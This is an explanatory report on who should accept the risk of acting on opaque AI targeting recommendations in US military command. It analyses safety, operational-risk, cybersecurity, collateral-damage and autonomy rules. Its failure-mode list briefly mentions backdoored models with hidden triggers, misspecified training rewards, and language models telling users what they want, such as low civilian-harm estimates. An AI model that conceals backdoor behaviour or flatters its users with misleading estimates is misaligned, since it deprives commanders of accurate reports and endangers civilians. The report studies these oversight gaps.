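# Who should hold authority to accept risk from opaque AI recommendations in military command

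## What it means to accept the risk of an AI recommendation

An AI decision aid is software that gives people assessments, proposed targets or courses of action but does not itself apply force. Armed forces use such aids because a modern headquarters collects far more information than its staff can read. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies to the US military. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The people who act on these aids often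 cannot find out why they produced a particular output, and some outputs will be wrong. People disagree about who should be entitled to decide to act on an output despite that risk, and who should answer for the decision if it turns out badly.

In a hypothetical strike, a decision aid at a headquarters merges drone video, intercepted calls and social media posts, and nominates a building as an enemy command post with a score of 0.9 out of 1. Nobody at the headquarters can explain why this building scored 0.9 and the one next door did not. An intelligence analyst looks at the imagery, sees nothing that contradicts the nomination and forwards it. A military lawyer says that a command post is a lawful target and asks about civilians nearby. The commander approves the strike, and an aircraft destroys the building.

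### Authority, accountability and liability

The commander in this example accepted a risk. Risk acceptance is a formal decision, made before the event, to proceed even though a known risk remains. Residual risk is the risk left after all planned safeguards are in place, and here it includes the chance that the building is an apartment house. The risk-acceptance authority is the person or office entitled to accept a given level of residual risk.

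Accountability is the duty to explain a decision afterwards and face consequences for it, whether or not anyone committed a crime. The consequences may be a reprimand, the loss of a command or questioning by a parliamentary committee. Legal liability is narrower, since a court has to find that someone broke a rule that carries a penalty or a duty to pay. A commander can be liable directly, for ordering an unlawful attack, or under the doctrine of command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates.

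*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 paper on language models in military decisions, says theorists still disagree about how to define responsibility and accountability, and how to assign them when people and machines work together. But in practice the three ideas can easily apply to different people. Suppose the building was an apartment house. A year earlier, a programme office accepted the risk of fielding software that makes some false nominations, but nobody in that office ever heard of this building. The commander had authority over this one strike, and is the person investigators interview and whose career suffers. A prosecutor may find nobody to charge, because a conviction for attacking civilians generally needs proof of a guilty state of mind and everyone honestly took the building for a command post. Or the prosecutor may charge only the analyst, who left out a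 report of children at the windows. Some philosophers see a further possibility, a "responsibility gap", in which someone ought to answer for the deaths but no person meets the conditions for blame.

### Why nobody can explain the 0.9

A system is opaque when its users cannot find out why it produced a particular output, so opacity depends partly on the users. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that no human could understand, including their developers, from systems that an expert could understand in principle but the user cannot. An analyst with ten minutes and no access to the model cannot explain the output of either kind. Jenna Burrell's earlier article *How the machine thinks* traced opacity to corporate or state secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and character of machine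 learning.

Machine learning is the hardest of these to remove. A large neural network learns to turn an image into a score through training, which adjusts a huge number of weights until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers do not write the rules it uses, and usually no single weight stands for "antenna" or "guard at the door". Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, replacing the old version before anyone has finished examining it.

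Secrecy could make a recommendation hard to check even if the model were simple. A contractor may protect its design, and an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal which sensor supplied a report. The US Army had a related problem with NGC2, a contractor-built command platform that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders. In an internal memo quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025), an Army technology official wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Anduril, one of the companies involved, replied that the memo described an outdated snapshot of the programme. By August 2026, an Army official said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). These checks address the security concern, but an analyst still couldn't use a code scan to find out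 why a building scored 0.9.

The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Merging data feeds is much of the product's appeal, but it can also obscure where a piece of information came from. In the example, an intercepted call and a social media post may both repeat the same rumour. Once the aid has combined them into one score, the analyst may be unable to tell whether two sources agree or one source appears twice.

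Asking the software for its reasons does not reliably make its recommendations less opaque. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) cites research showing that models with built-in explanations can be as opaque in use as models without them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications, so a fluent paragraph about antennas on the roof may have nothing to do with what produced the score.

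How often the aid is wrong is a separate question from whether anyone can explain its scores. Testers could run it on a thousand buildings whose real use they already know, pick out those that scored about 0.9, and count the command posts among them. If nine in ten were command posts, the headquarters would know that a score of 0.9 meant about a 90 percent chance of a command post under the test conditions, but not why any particular building received that score. Without such a test, the headquarters cannot assume that 0.9 means a 90 percent chance. Conversely, a printed checklist of antennas, guards and parked vehicles is transparent, but perhaps nobody has ever counted how often it misleads.

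A commander who knows that one in ten of an AI system's target nominations is false still does not know whether a particular nomination is false. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next toss is as uncertain as ever.

A commander who knows the risk can accept or refuse it, but one who has only the AI's score is accepting a risk that nobody has measured, and it is not obvious that this counts as risk acceptance at all. There is little public evidence about this risk for Maven. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The Pentagon may hold unpublished test results.

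### What decision aids do

Under US policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these weapons from decision aids by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision aid leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision aids.

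Some systems can either recommend an action or take it themselves. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air defence system. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has picked out, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. The hardware is the same in both modes, so how a headquarters configures a system can matter more than what type of system it is.

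The protection a human check provides depends on what the person can see. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action, so the error causes no harm. A mistake about a building is harder to catch. A command post and an apartment house may look alike from above, and the analyst who checks the imagery may have no independent way to tell which it is.

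Present systems vary widely. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes narrow tools, such as one from the company Primer that finds, translates and summarises Russian speech in intercepted audio. It also describes two Israeli systems that nominate targets. Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on signs such as calling patterns and frequent changes of address, and Gospel locates buildings and other structures. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says that a human must approve any lethal action.

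*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a system such as Maven: taking in data, generating insights for particular users, letting those users build their own displays and reports, automating steps that follow a decision, sharing a common picture, and connecting directly to other military software. The last function lets Maven send the target data and the fire order straight to an artillery unit once a human approves.

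Language models have extended military AI from finding things to proposing what to do about them. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a research testbed that helps soldiers draft courses of action, partly by letting them draw their intentions on a shared map. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets.

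### How they fail

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the fullest catalogue of failures. Researchers have observed the technical ones in experiments with advanced models. That they would also occur in a headquarters is a plausible inference, not yet a documented record. With additions from Probasco and colleagues and from CSET, the ways a building could wrongly score 0.9, or a strike on it wrongly look acceptable, include these:

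- The setting differs from the one in which the model learned. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily manage in Germany or Russia. A model that learned from one army's command posts may be as lost with another's.
- The data are old, sparse or deliberately false. The enemy staff may have moved out last month, or may be faking radio traffic to draw a strike.
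- An adversary has tampered with the model, for instance by planting behaviour that stays hidden in testing and appears only under a particular trigger.
- Training rewarded slightly the wrong thing, so that the aid favours targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter.
- A language model produces what its users seem to want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm. In simulated nuclear crises, language models have also leaned towards escalation when time was short.
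- Users stretch a general-purpose tool to jobs that nobody tested. A chat interface makes this easy, since it will accept any question.
- People defer to the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence should have raised doubt, and the skill needed to notice such evidence may fade with disuse.

Very different faults can look the same on the analyst's screen. The number of agents adds another problem. A Pentagon intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them is nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

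### Who does what

A chain of command is the line of authority through which orders pass down and reports pass up. In the United States it runs from the president and the defence secretary to the commanders of regional and functional commands, then to the units below them. Several of the key people in the example are outside this chain or high up in it.

The operator is the person who uses the software, here the analyst. The staff around the analyst includes intelligence officers who develop the target, planners who match it to a weapon and an aircraft, and specialists who prepare the collateral damage estimate, a structured forecast of civilian harm that helps determine who must approve the strike. The legal adviser, in the US forces a Judge Advocate General officer, advises on the law but has no approval role. The approving commander authorizes the strike, within limits that superiors have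 set.

The aid can contribute to nearly all of this work. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example, the software supplies the ranked target list, the confidence levels, the strike options and the estimate of civilian harm. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a new plan using only aircraft already overhead. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the commander and the lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. A commander in that position relies on several outputs of one system, and an error in one may not show up in the others.

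There may also be fewer people in between. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. This is a real gain in efficiency, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who might have asked about the apartment house.

The programme office is further away. It buys the system, arranges its testing and manages its updates. Blanchard and Bruun observe that some targeting decisions happen as early as design, when developers settle general types or models of target, so someone may have decided what counts as a command post long before the strike. Political leaders set the rules for using force and decide how fast the software spreads. Harper reported that in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary directed that Maven become a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year.

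### Four rival answers

Some argue that the commander who acts on an AI recommendation should have the power to accept its risk, because that officer knows the situation, makes the decision and already answers for the results. Others would reserve that power for a more senior authority, who is further from the pressure of the moment and better placed to refuse. A third group would give it to those who design, test and field the system, since only they can learn how often it is wrong and change it. The most sceptical view is that no individual can validly accept the risk, because nobody can knowingly take on a danger that nobody understands, least of all on behalf of the people it could harm.

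## Who accepts risk under existing military rules

US forces have four schemes that each partly cover who may accept the risk that the 0.9 was wrong, but no single rule covers it all. The schemes deal with equipment safety, the hazards of an operation, cybersecurity, and civilian harm from a planned strike. In three of them, greater risks require acceptance by a more senior person. Under the cybersecurity scheme, one named official for each system accepts the risk, whatever its size.

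### The safety of equipment

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how to find the hazards in a new system, reduce them and get a decision on whatever remains. It defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to one. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the mishap would be and how likely it is. Severity has four grades:

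- Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: permanent partial disability, hospital treatment for at least three people, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
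- Negligible: anything less.

A hazard that could kill one mechanic and a hazard that could kill forty residents of an apartment house are both catastrophic.

Probability runs from frequent to improbable, and each grade has one description for a single item and another for a whole fleet. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible in the life of one item, and something a fleet can reasonably expect to happen. "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. Engineers should use real data on frequency if they have any, and otherwise fall back on the verbal descriptions. The two ratings together give the risk level:

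| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard leaves the choice of accepter to other Pentagon instructions, and the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns it by level of risk. The programme manager, who heads the programme office, accepts low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees several such offices. High risks go to a component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service, or to the defense acquisition executive, who has that role for the whole Pentagon. For serious and high risks, a "user representative", a command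 that speaks for the system's users, must also concur at a level equal to the accepter's. The accepter must decide before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, and again if field experience reveals a higher risk.

These rules were still in force in 2026. At the start of September, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of Pentagon instructions, showed no changes to 5000.88. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, from September 2023, as the current edition of MIL-STD-882E. A working group later counted 62 gaps in the standard, and a revision may follow, according to Pentagon slides from NDIA (2024), a defence industry association. But the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, still relies on 882E. Some job titles have changed. In July the U.S. Air Force (2026) renamed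 its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives".

Under this scheme, only people who develop or buy equipment can accept risk. The commander who ordered the strike on the building has no role in it, except perhaps through the user representative, and nobody represents the people inside the building.

### Rating the aid that scored the building

Software gets separate treatment. Under the Department of Defense's standard, engineers cannot rate it by severity and probability alone, because the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. They ask instead how much control the software has, and choose among five categories:

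- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can reliably step in before harm occurs.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. This category also covers displays that call for an immediate, predetermined response from the operator.
- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards guard against each hazard.
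- Category 4, influential: the software produces safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
- Category 5, no safety impact.

The category and the severity together give a criticality index, which fixes how much analysis and testing the programme must do. If the programme leaves that work unfinished, the index also fixes the level of risk that someone has to accept. When the worst outcome is death, the results are these:

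| Category | Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High | Component or defense acquisition executive |
| 3 | 2 | The same, without analysis of code | Serious | Program executive officer level |
| 4 | 3 | The same, without analysis of code or design | Medium | Programme manager |

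The aid in the example only informs, so it seems to fit the "influential" category, which gives it an index of 3. The programme may skip the design and code analysis that an autonomous weapon would need, but it must still do in-depth safety testing. If it skips the testing too, it records the software's contribution to the risk as medium, and the programme manager may accept that without a user representative's formal concurrence. The same manager decides whether to pay for the missing work, and can therefore save money by accepting the risk.

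But "influential" is a poor fit for an aid to lethal decisions. That category covers "safety-related" information, which the standard reserves for mishaps of marginal or negligible severity. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", the term used in category 3. If the aid belongs in category 3, the index is 2, unfinished work makes the risk serious, and the decision moves up to the program executive officer. Category 3 is also an imperfect fit, because it presupposes several independent safeguards. The headquarters had one analyst, who looked at imagery that may have misled the software as well. The lawyer and the commander relied on the analyst, so they added little independent protection.

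An engineer could defend either category. The standard's matrix has an entry for influential software that can cause death, so its drafters evidently thought the combination possible. The choice of category determines which official signs to accept the risk.

The ordinary risk matrix can give a third answer. Suppose the programme does all the required work and finds that false nominations will probably get someone killed over the life of the system. The matrix rates a death with "occasional" probability as a high risk, which only an acquisition executive may accept. To lower the rating to medium, the programme would have to show that such a death was improbable. So a programme that does its testing may need approval from a much more senior official than one that skips it. The software tables do not rate the whole hazard, but a careful safety office could prevent this mismatch by rating it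 as well as the software's share.

The standard also ranks safeguards by how well they work, from removing the hazard through design down to procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An analyst's check of the imagery is a procedure, so a programme that calls its aid "influential" because a human makes the decision, and adds no other safeguard, is relying on the weakest kind of protection against these hazards.

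### Whether a mistaken strike is a mishap

This applies only if the deaths would count as a mishap, and a mishap involves unintentional death. The commander intended to destroy the building and kill the people in it, and the aircraft and bomb worked as designed.

The wording gives some support to the view that such a strike falls outside the standard. The definition of a mishap explicitly includes environmental harm from planned events but does not mention deaths from planned events. The foreword refers to protecting personnel from "accidental death", and 5000.88 covers the whole subject under environment, safety and occupational health, a heading that suggests hazards such as faulty brakes and toxic fumes more than target selection.

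Nobody at the headquarters, however, intended to kill civilians. They intended to kill an enemy staff and were mistaken about who was there. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) is consistent with calling such deaths unintentional. It defines fratricide as the unintentional killing or wounding of friendly or neutral personnel by friendly firepower, even though soldiers who kill their own side have often aimed deliberately at people they misidentified. MIL-STD-882E also requires engineers to consider the effects of hazards on the public. Treating deaths from mistaken targeting as unintentional is the more natural reading of the word, but a safety office that has spent decades on accidents may not adopt it unprompted.

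If a mistaken strike counts as a mishap, the programme office has to record false nominations as a hazard, find someone to accept the remaining risk, and help investigators after the most serious cases. If it does not, the aid can enter service without that hazard in its safety file, and no acquisition official will have accepted the risk of a wrong target. User complaints could still reopen the matter later, since the standard treats user feedback as well as mishap reports as evidence of new hazards.

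### The hazards of an operation

Under ATP 5-19 the commander is the risk-acceptance authority. The manual covers everything from road marches to combat, and its method resembles the engineers' one. The staff identify hazards, rate them, add controls, and rate them again to find the residual risk. The levels are different, however:

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
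|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The U.S. Army manual gives rough benchmarks for the first two columns. An event is frequent if, without proper controls, it will occur given about 500 exposures to the hazard, and likely if it will occur at some point given about 1,000. Death and "unacceptable collateral damage" are catastrophic, while "significant collateral damage" is only critical. The manual does not define the boundary between significant and unacceptable damage, so a staff officer has some freedom in choosing the row.

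Each commander tells subordinates how much risk they may accept. If a subordinate's controls cannot bring the risk within that tolerance, the decision must go to the next level up. Command policy and Army regulations such as AR 385-10, rather than the manual, set which ranks may accept each level of risk. A division might, for instance, let its battalion commanders accept medium risks and reserve extremely high ones for its general. The person who decides should have both the resources to add controls and the authority to accept the remaining risk. This is a practical reason to send a decision upwards, since a general can find another drone to watch the building overnight, which a captain often cannot do.

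Engineers and commanders use some of the same risk labels to mean different things. "High" is the top level for an engineer but the second level for a commander. A "medium" rating for the aid's software may mean that the programme never finished its safety work on something that could kill people, while "medium" on a commander's worksheet means the mission may suffer somewhat. A staff officer who copied the programme's rating onto the worksheet would make the aid look safer than anyone had shown it to be.

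### The official who signs for the network

Instruction 8510.01, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), requires each system to have an authorizing official and a current authorization to operate. The official must work for the government, have expertise in the technology and complete training for the role. Under U.S. Army guidance (2025), only this person in the organization can accept security and privacy risk, so a commander who urgently wants the software cannot accept the risk instead.

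The authorizing official accepts the risk that someone will break into the system, steal its data or tamper with it. That probably includes the risk that an adversary has planted hidden behaviour in the model, but it does not include the risk that the model makes ordinary mistakes. The aid could be validly authorized, run on a secure network and still be wrong about one building in ten.

An authorization usually lasts three years and assumes no major changes to the system's cybersecurity posture, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2023). If developers retrain the model during that time, it could score the same buildings quite differently while its passwords, encryption and network connections stay the same. In that case, the security rules would not clearly require a new decision.

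The Pentagon is moving towards more continuous checks. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which includes constant monitoring of systems in use. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement for the older framework, but a year later the Department of War's list of instructions still included Instruction 8510.01. In September 2026 the department issued *DoWI 8430.01* (Department of War, 2026), which has sections on continuous monitoring and on evidence for assessment. Such monitoring would help with false nominations only if somebody measured the model's accuracy as well as its security.

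### Civilian harm and the rank of the approver

Approval of a planned strike depends partly on the collateral damage estimate. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on the method, CJCSI 3160.01, set out five levels of analysis. At the first levels, staff confirm the target and check for civilian or protected sites nearby. At the next, they consider which weapon, fuze and direction of attack would spare those sites. At the fifth, they estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. Staff go on to the next level only if the risk to civilians still looks too high.

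No rank is permanently tied to any of these levels. Rules of engagement set the thresholds for each operation, and governments usually keep them secret. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to press reports, the defence secretary had to approve airstrikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Israeli forces have reportedly used their own casualty thresholds.

This scheme comes closest to the decision in the example, and unlike MIL-STD-882E it distinguishes one death from forty. But its first step is for staff to positively identify the target, and the later steps depend on that identification. If staff have wrongly classified the building as an enemy command post, they treat the people inside as enemy personnel and count only the civilians nearby, so their estimate might be two when the true figure is forty. A colonel may be able to approve the strike at that estimate,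 when an estimate of forty might have sent it to the defence secretary. A false nomination can therefore put the wrong building on the list and keep the strike away from the senior people who might have questioned it.

### Where an opaque aid breaks the assumptions

Everyone in the example could have followed the rules. The programme manager accepted a medium software risk, the authorizing official accepted the security risk, the casualty estimate stayed under the threshold, and the commander accepted the remaining risk. The error still got through because the rules assume that someone can list the hazard and estimate its probability, and that whoever accepts the risk understands both.

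Under the U.S. Army manual, staff should trace each hazard from its source, through a mechanism, to an outcome. For example, a wet road causes a vehicle to hydroplane and hit a tree. Staff should keep asking why until they run out of logical answers. Suppose a strike kills residents because the headquarters mistook their home for a command post, and it made that mistake because an AI system gave the building a score of 0.9. If nobody knows why the building got that score, staff can't trace the hazard back to anything that a control could fix.

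The staff can still list "false nomination" as a hazard, just as armies accept munitions with a known dud rate without explaining each dud. But such a broad entry does not show that the aid goes wrong in, say, districts with many rooftop antennas. More rigorous analysis of the software helps less than expected from the tables, because the code of a neural network does not contain the rules behind its scores. A programme could complete every task for the most dangerous category and still be unable to explain a score.

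Probability is harder still, because the chance of a wrongful strike depends on people as well as software. Suppose that one nomination in ten is false, and that one in twenty of those false nominations is a building full of civilians. That makes one such building in every 200 nominations. If the analyst catches nine of these errors out of ten, one in 2,000 gets through:

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

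The staff could call this "occasional" under the Army's benchmarks, which makes it a high risk. If whatever misleads the software also misleads the analyst, the analyst catches none of the errors. The rate then rises to one in 200, which is "frequent", and the risk becomes extremely high. At 340 nominations a day, the pace of strikes that the Pentagon reported for the Iran campaign, the first rate would lead to one such strike about every six days and the second to more than one a day.

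These figures are invented. A headquarters would need real ones, and the last factor is the hardest to find. Testing the software alone can supply the first factor, within limits, but testers would have to study the analyst and the aid together to learn how often the analyst catches the aid's mistakes. When nobody knows what the aid responds to, it is also hard to guess whether the analyst is responding to the same thing.

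The rules require very different things of the person who accepts the risk. The authorizing official must have expertise in the technology. Under the Army manual, the commander who decides relies instead on subordinates to report specific information about hazards. The analyst in the example had only a score and an image to report, and no reason to object. Referring the decision to a general would have brought more drones and more time, which might have been enough to save the building, but the general would have known no more than the analyst about why the building scored 0.9.

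## What US policy on autonomy covers and leaves out

Under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon already sends some AI risks to its most senior officials before anyone may use the system. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with the present version in January 2023. It covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only what a person has selected. The software that scored the building at 0.9 probably falls outside the directive, and would not go to the senior officials even if it were covered.

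### The standard of human judgment

The directive requires that the design of these weapons let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles may sensibly let a computer fire the interceptors, whereas a staff planning tomorrow's strike on a building has hours. The standard does not require anyone to control the weapon at every moment, so in some cases a commander could satisfy it by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

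Other duties are more concrete. The armed services must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and certify that operators have had suitable training. Lawyers must review each weapon. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders must also use each weapon as its designers and testers intended.

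These duties leave open who accepts the remaining risk. According to the directive's glossary, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The glossary lists a broad range of failures, including human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors and enemy decoys. But it gives no figure for an acceptable level and no general rule about who sets one.

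It is slightly unclear whether the strike on the apartment house was an unintended engagement, for the same reason that it may not count as a "mishap". Under the directive's definition, an engagement is unintended if it directs force at persons or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Since the definition mentions persons as well as objects, the better reading includes the families inside. Even so, a test team may look hard for missiles that veer towards the wrong vehicle and never look for cases where headquarters misidentified a building and the missile hit it as directed.

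### Who reviews an autonomous weapon

Senior review requires two approvals, each by three officials who must all agree, so any one of them can stop a weapon. Before formal development, the approvers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US forces. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The approvers have the support of a working group with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

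The review before development mostly concerns design and plans. Officials check, for example, that the weapon will end an engagement or request more input if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence from realistic tests. They also check that operators and commanders are trained on the weapon's limits, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

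An approval covers a type of weapon, and the commander still decides on each use. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside the old approval. This is a stronger safeguard than the cybersecurity authorization, because retraining a model might never trigger a new review of that authorization.

Four groups of weapons are exempt:

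- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people.
- Autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

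The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of the four participating officials requests a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the military must still test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality.

Outsiders know very little about how often officials have used this process. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or waivers. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no report that the United States had authorized the deployment of an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no Pentagon statement that it had not. It may be that no such weapon has been approved, or that the approvals are secret.

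Programmes may also be designing weapons to stay exempt from senior review. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has advertised them as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. The definitions depend on what a weapon is intended to do, so a policy choice about how to operate the same hardware can determine whether three senior officials review it.

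### Why an aid that nominates targets escapes

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The aid in the example did not launch anything, so a programme office that regards it as stand-alone software can conclude that it does not have to meet the directive's requirements.

A lawyer might object that the directive does cover the aid, as part of a larger weapon system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which has defined it as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need. Maven, for example, connects directly to artillery units, so the lawyer could count the software, the network and the gun as one weapon system.

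Even so, the combined system would be exempt from senior review because it would count as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. The definition expressly allows software to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and rank the selected ones, provided an operator keeps control over the decision to select. In the example, the commander made that decision.

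The remaining argument, that the software made the selection, is a weak reading of the directive, which lists identification and cueing among the jobs a machine may do. The argument relies on the directive's definition of target selection as identifying a target for engagement. It holds that the aid did this when it picked the building out of thousands, and that the analyst and the commander added almost nothing. That may be a fair description of what happened. But the directive does not specify how long an operator must look at a nomination or what the operator must know about it, so a commander who studies the file for an hour and one who approves it in ten seconds have both kept control over the decision, at least formally.

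The classification makes a large difference to what the directive requires:

| Requirement | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Aid that is not a weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing and a legal review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology and data that relevant staff can audit and explain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written record of why senior review does not apply | Only if exempt | Yes | No |
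| Senior review | Yes, unless exempt | No | No |

Other rules still apply to the aid, including the safety standard and its software control categories. But an autonomous weapon that attacks a few radars may need two rounds of approval at the top of the Pentagon, while an aid that nominates hundreds of buildings a day may need none, because a person decides whether to attack what the aid nominates. Whether that justifies the difference depends on how many of the aid's errors the person catches, and the directive does not require anyone to find out for aids it does not cover.

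Under the policy, a headquarters that set the combined system to send fire orders without human approval would be creating an autonomous weapon. The combatant commander would have to obtain senior approval beforehand, unless one of the other exemptions applied.

### What traceability requires

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles apply to all of its AI capabilities, so they cover more than the review does. The defense secretary adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and the directive repeats them for weapons. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.

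Traceability bears most directly on opacity. It requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", supported by transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. These requirements cover how a system was built and how it works in general, but they don't include a reason for each output, so an analyst could have all of this and still not know why the building scored 0.9. The documents might describe where the training images came from, how engineers trained the model and what it is for. They would help an investigator, and the analyst might learn from them that the training data included few buildings in this region.

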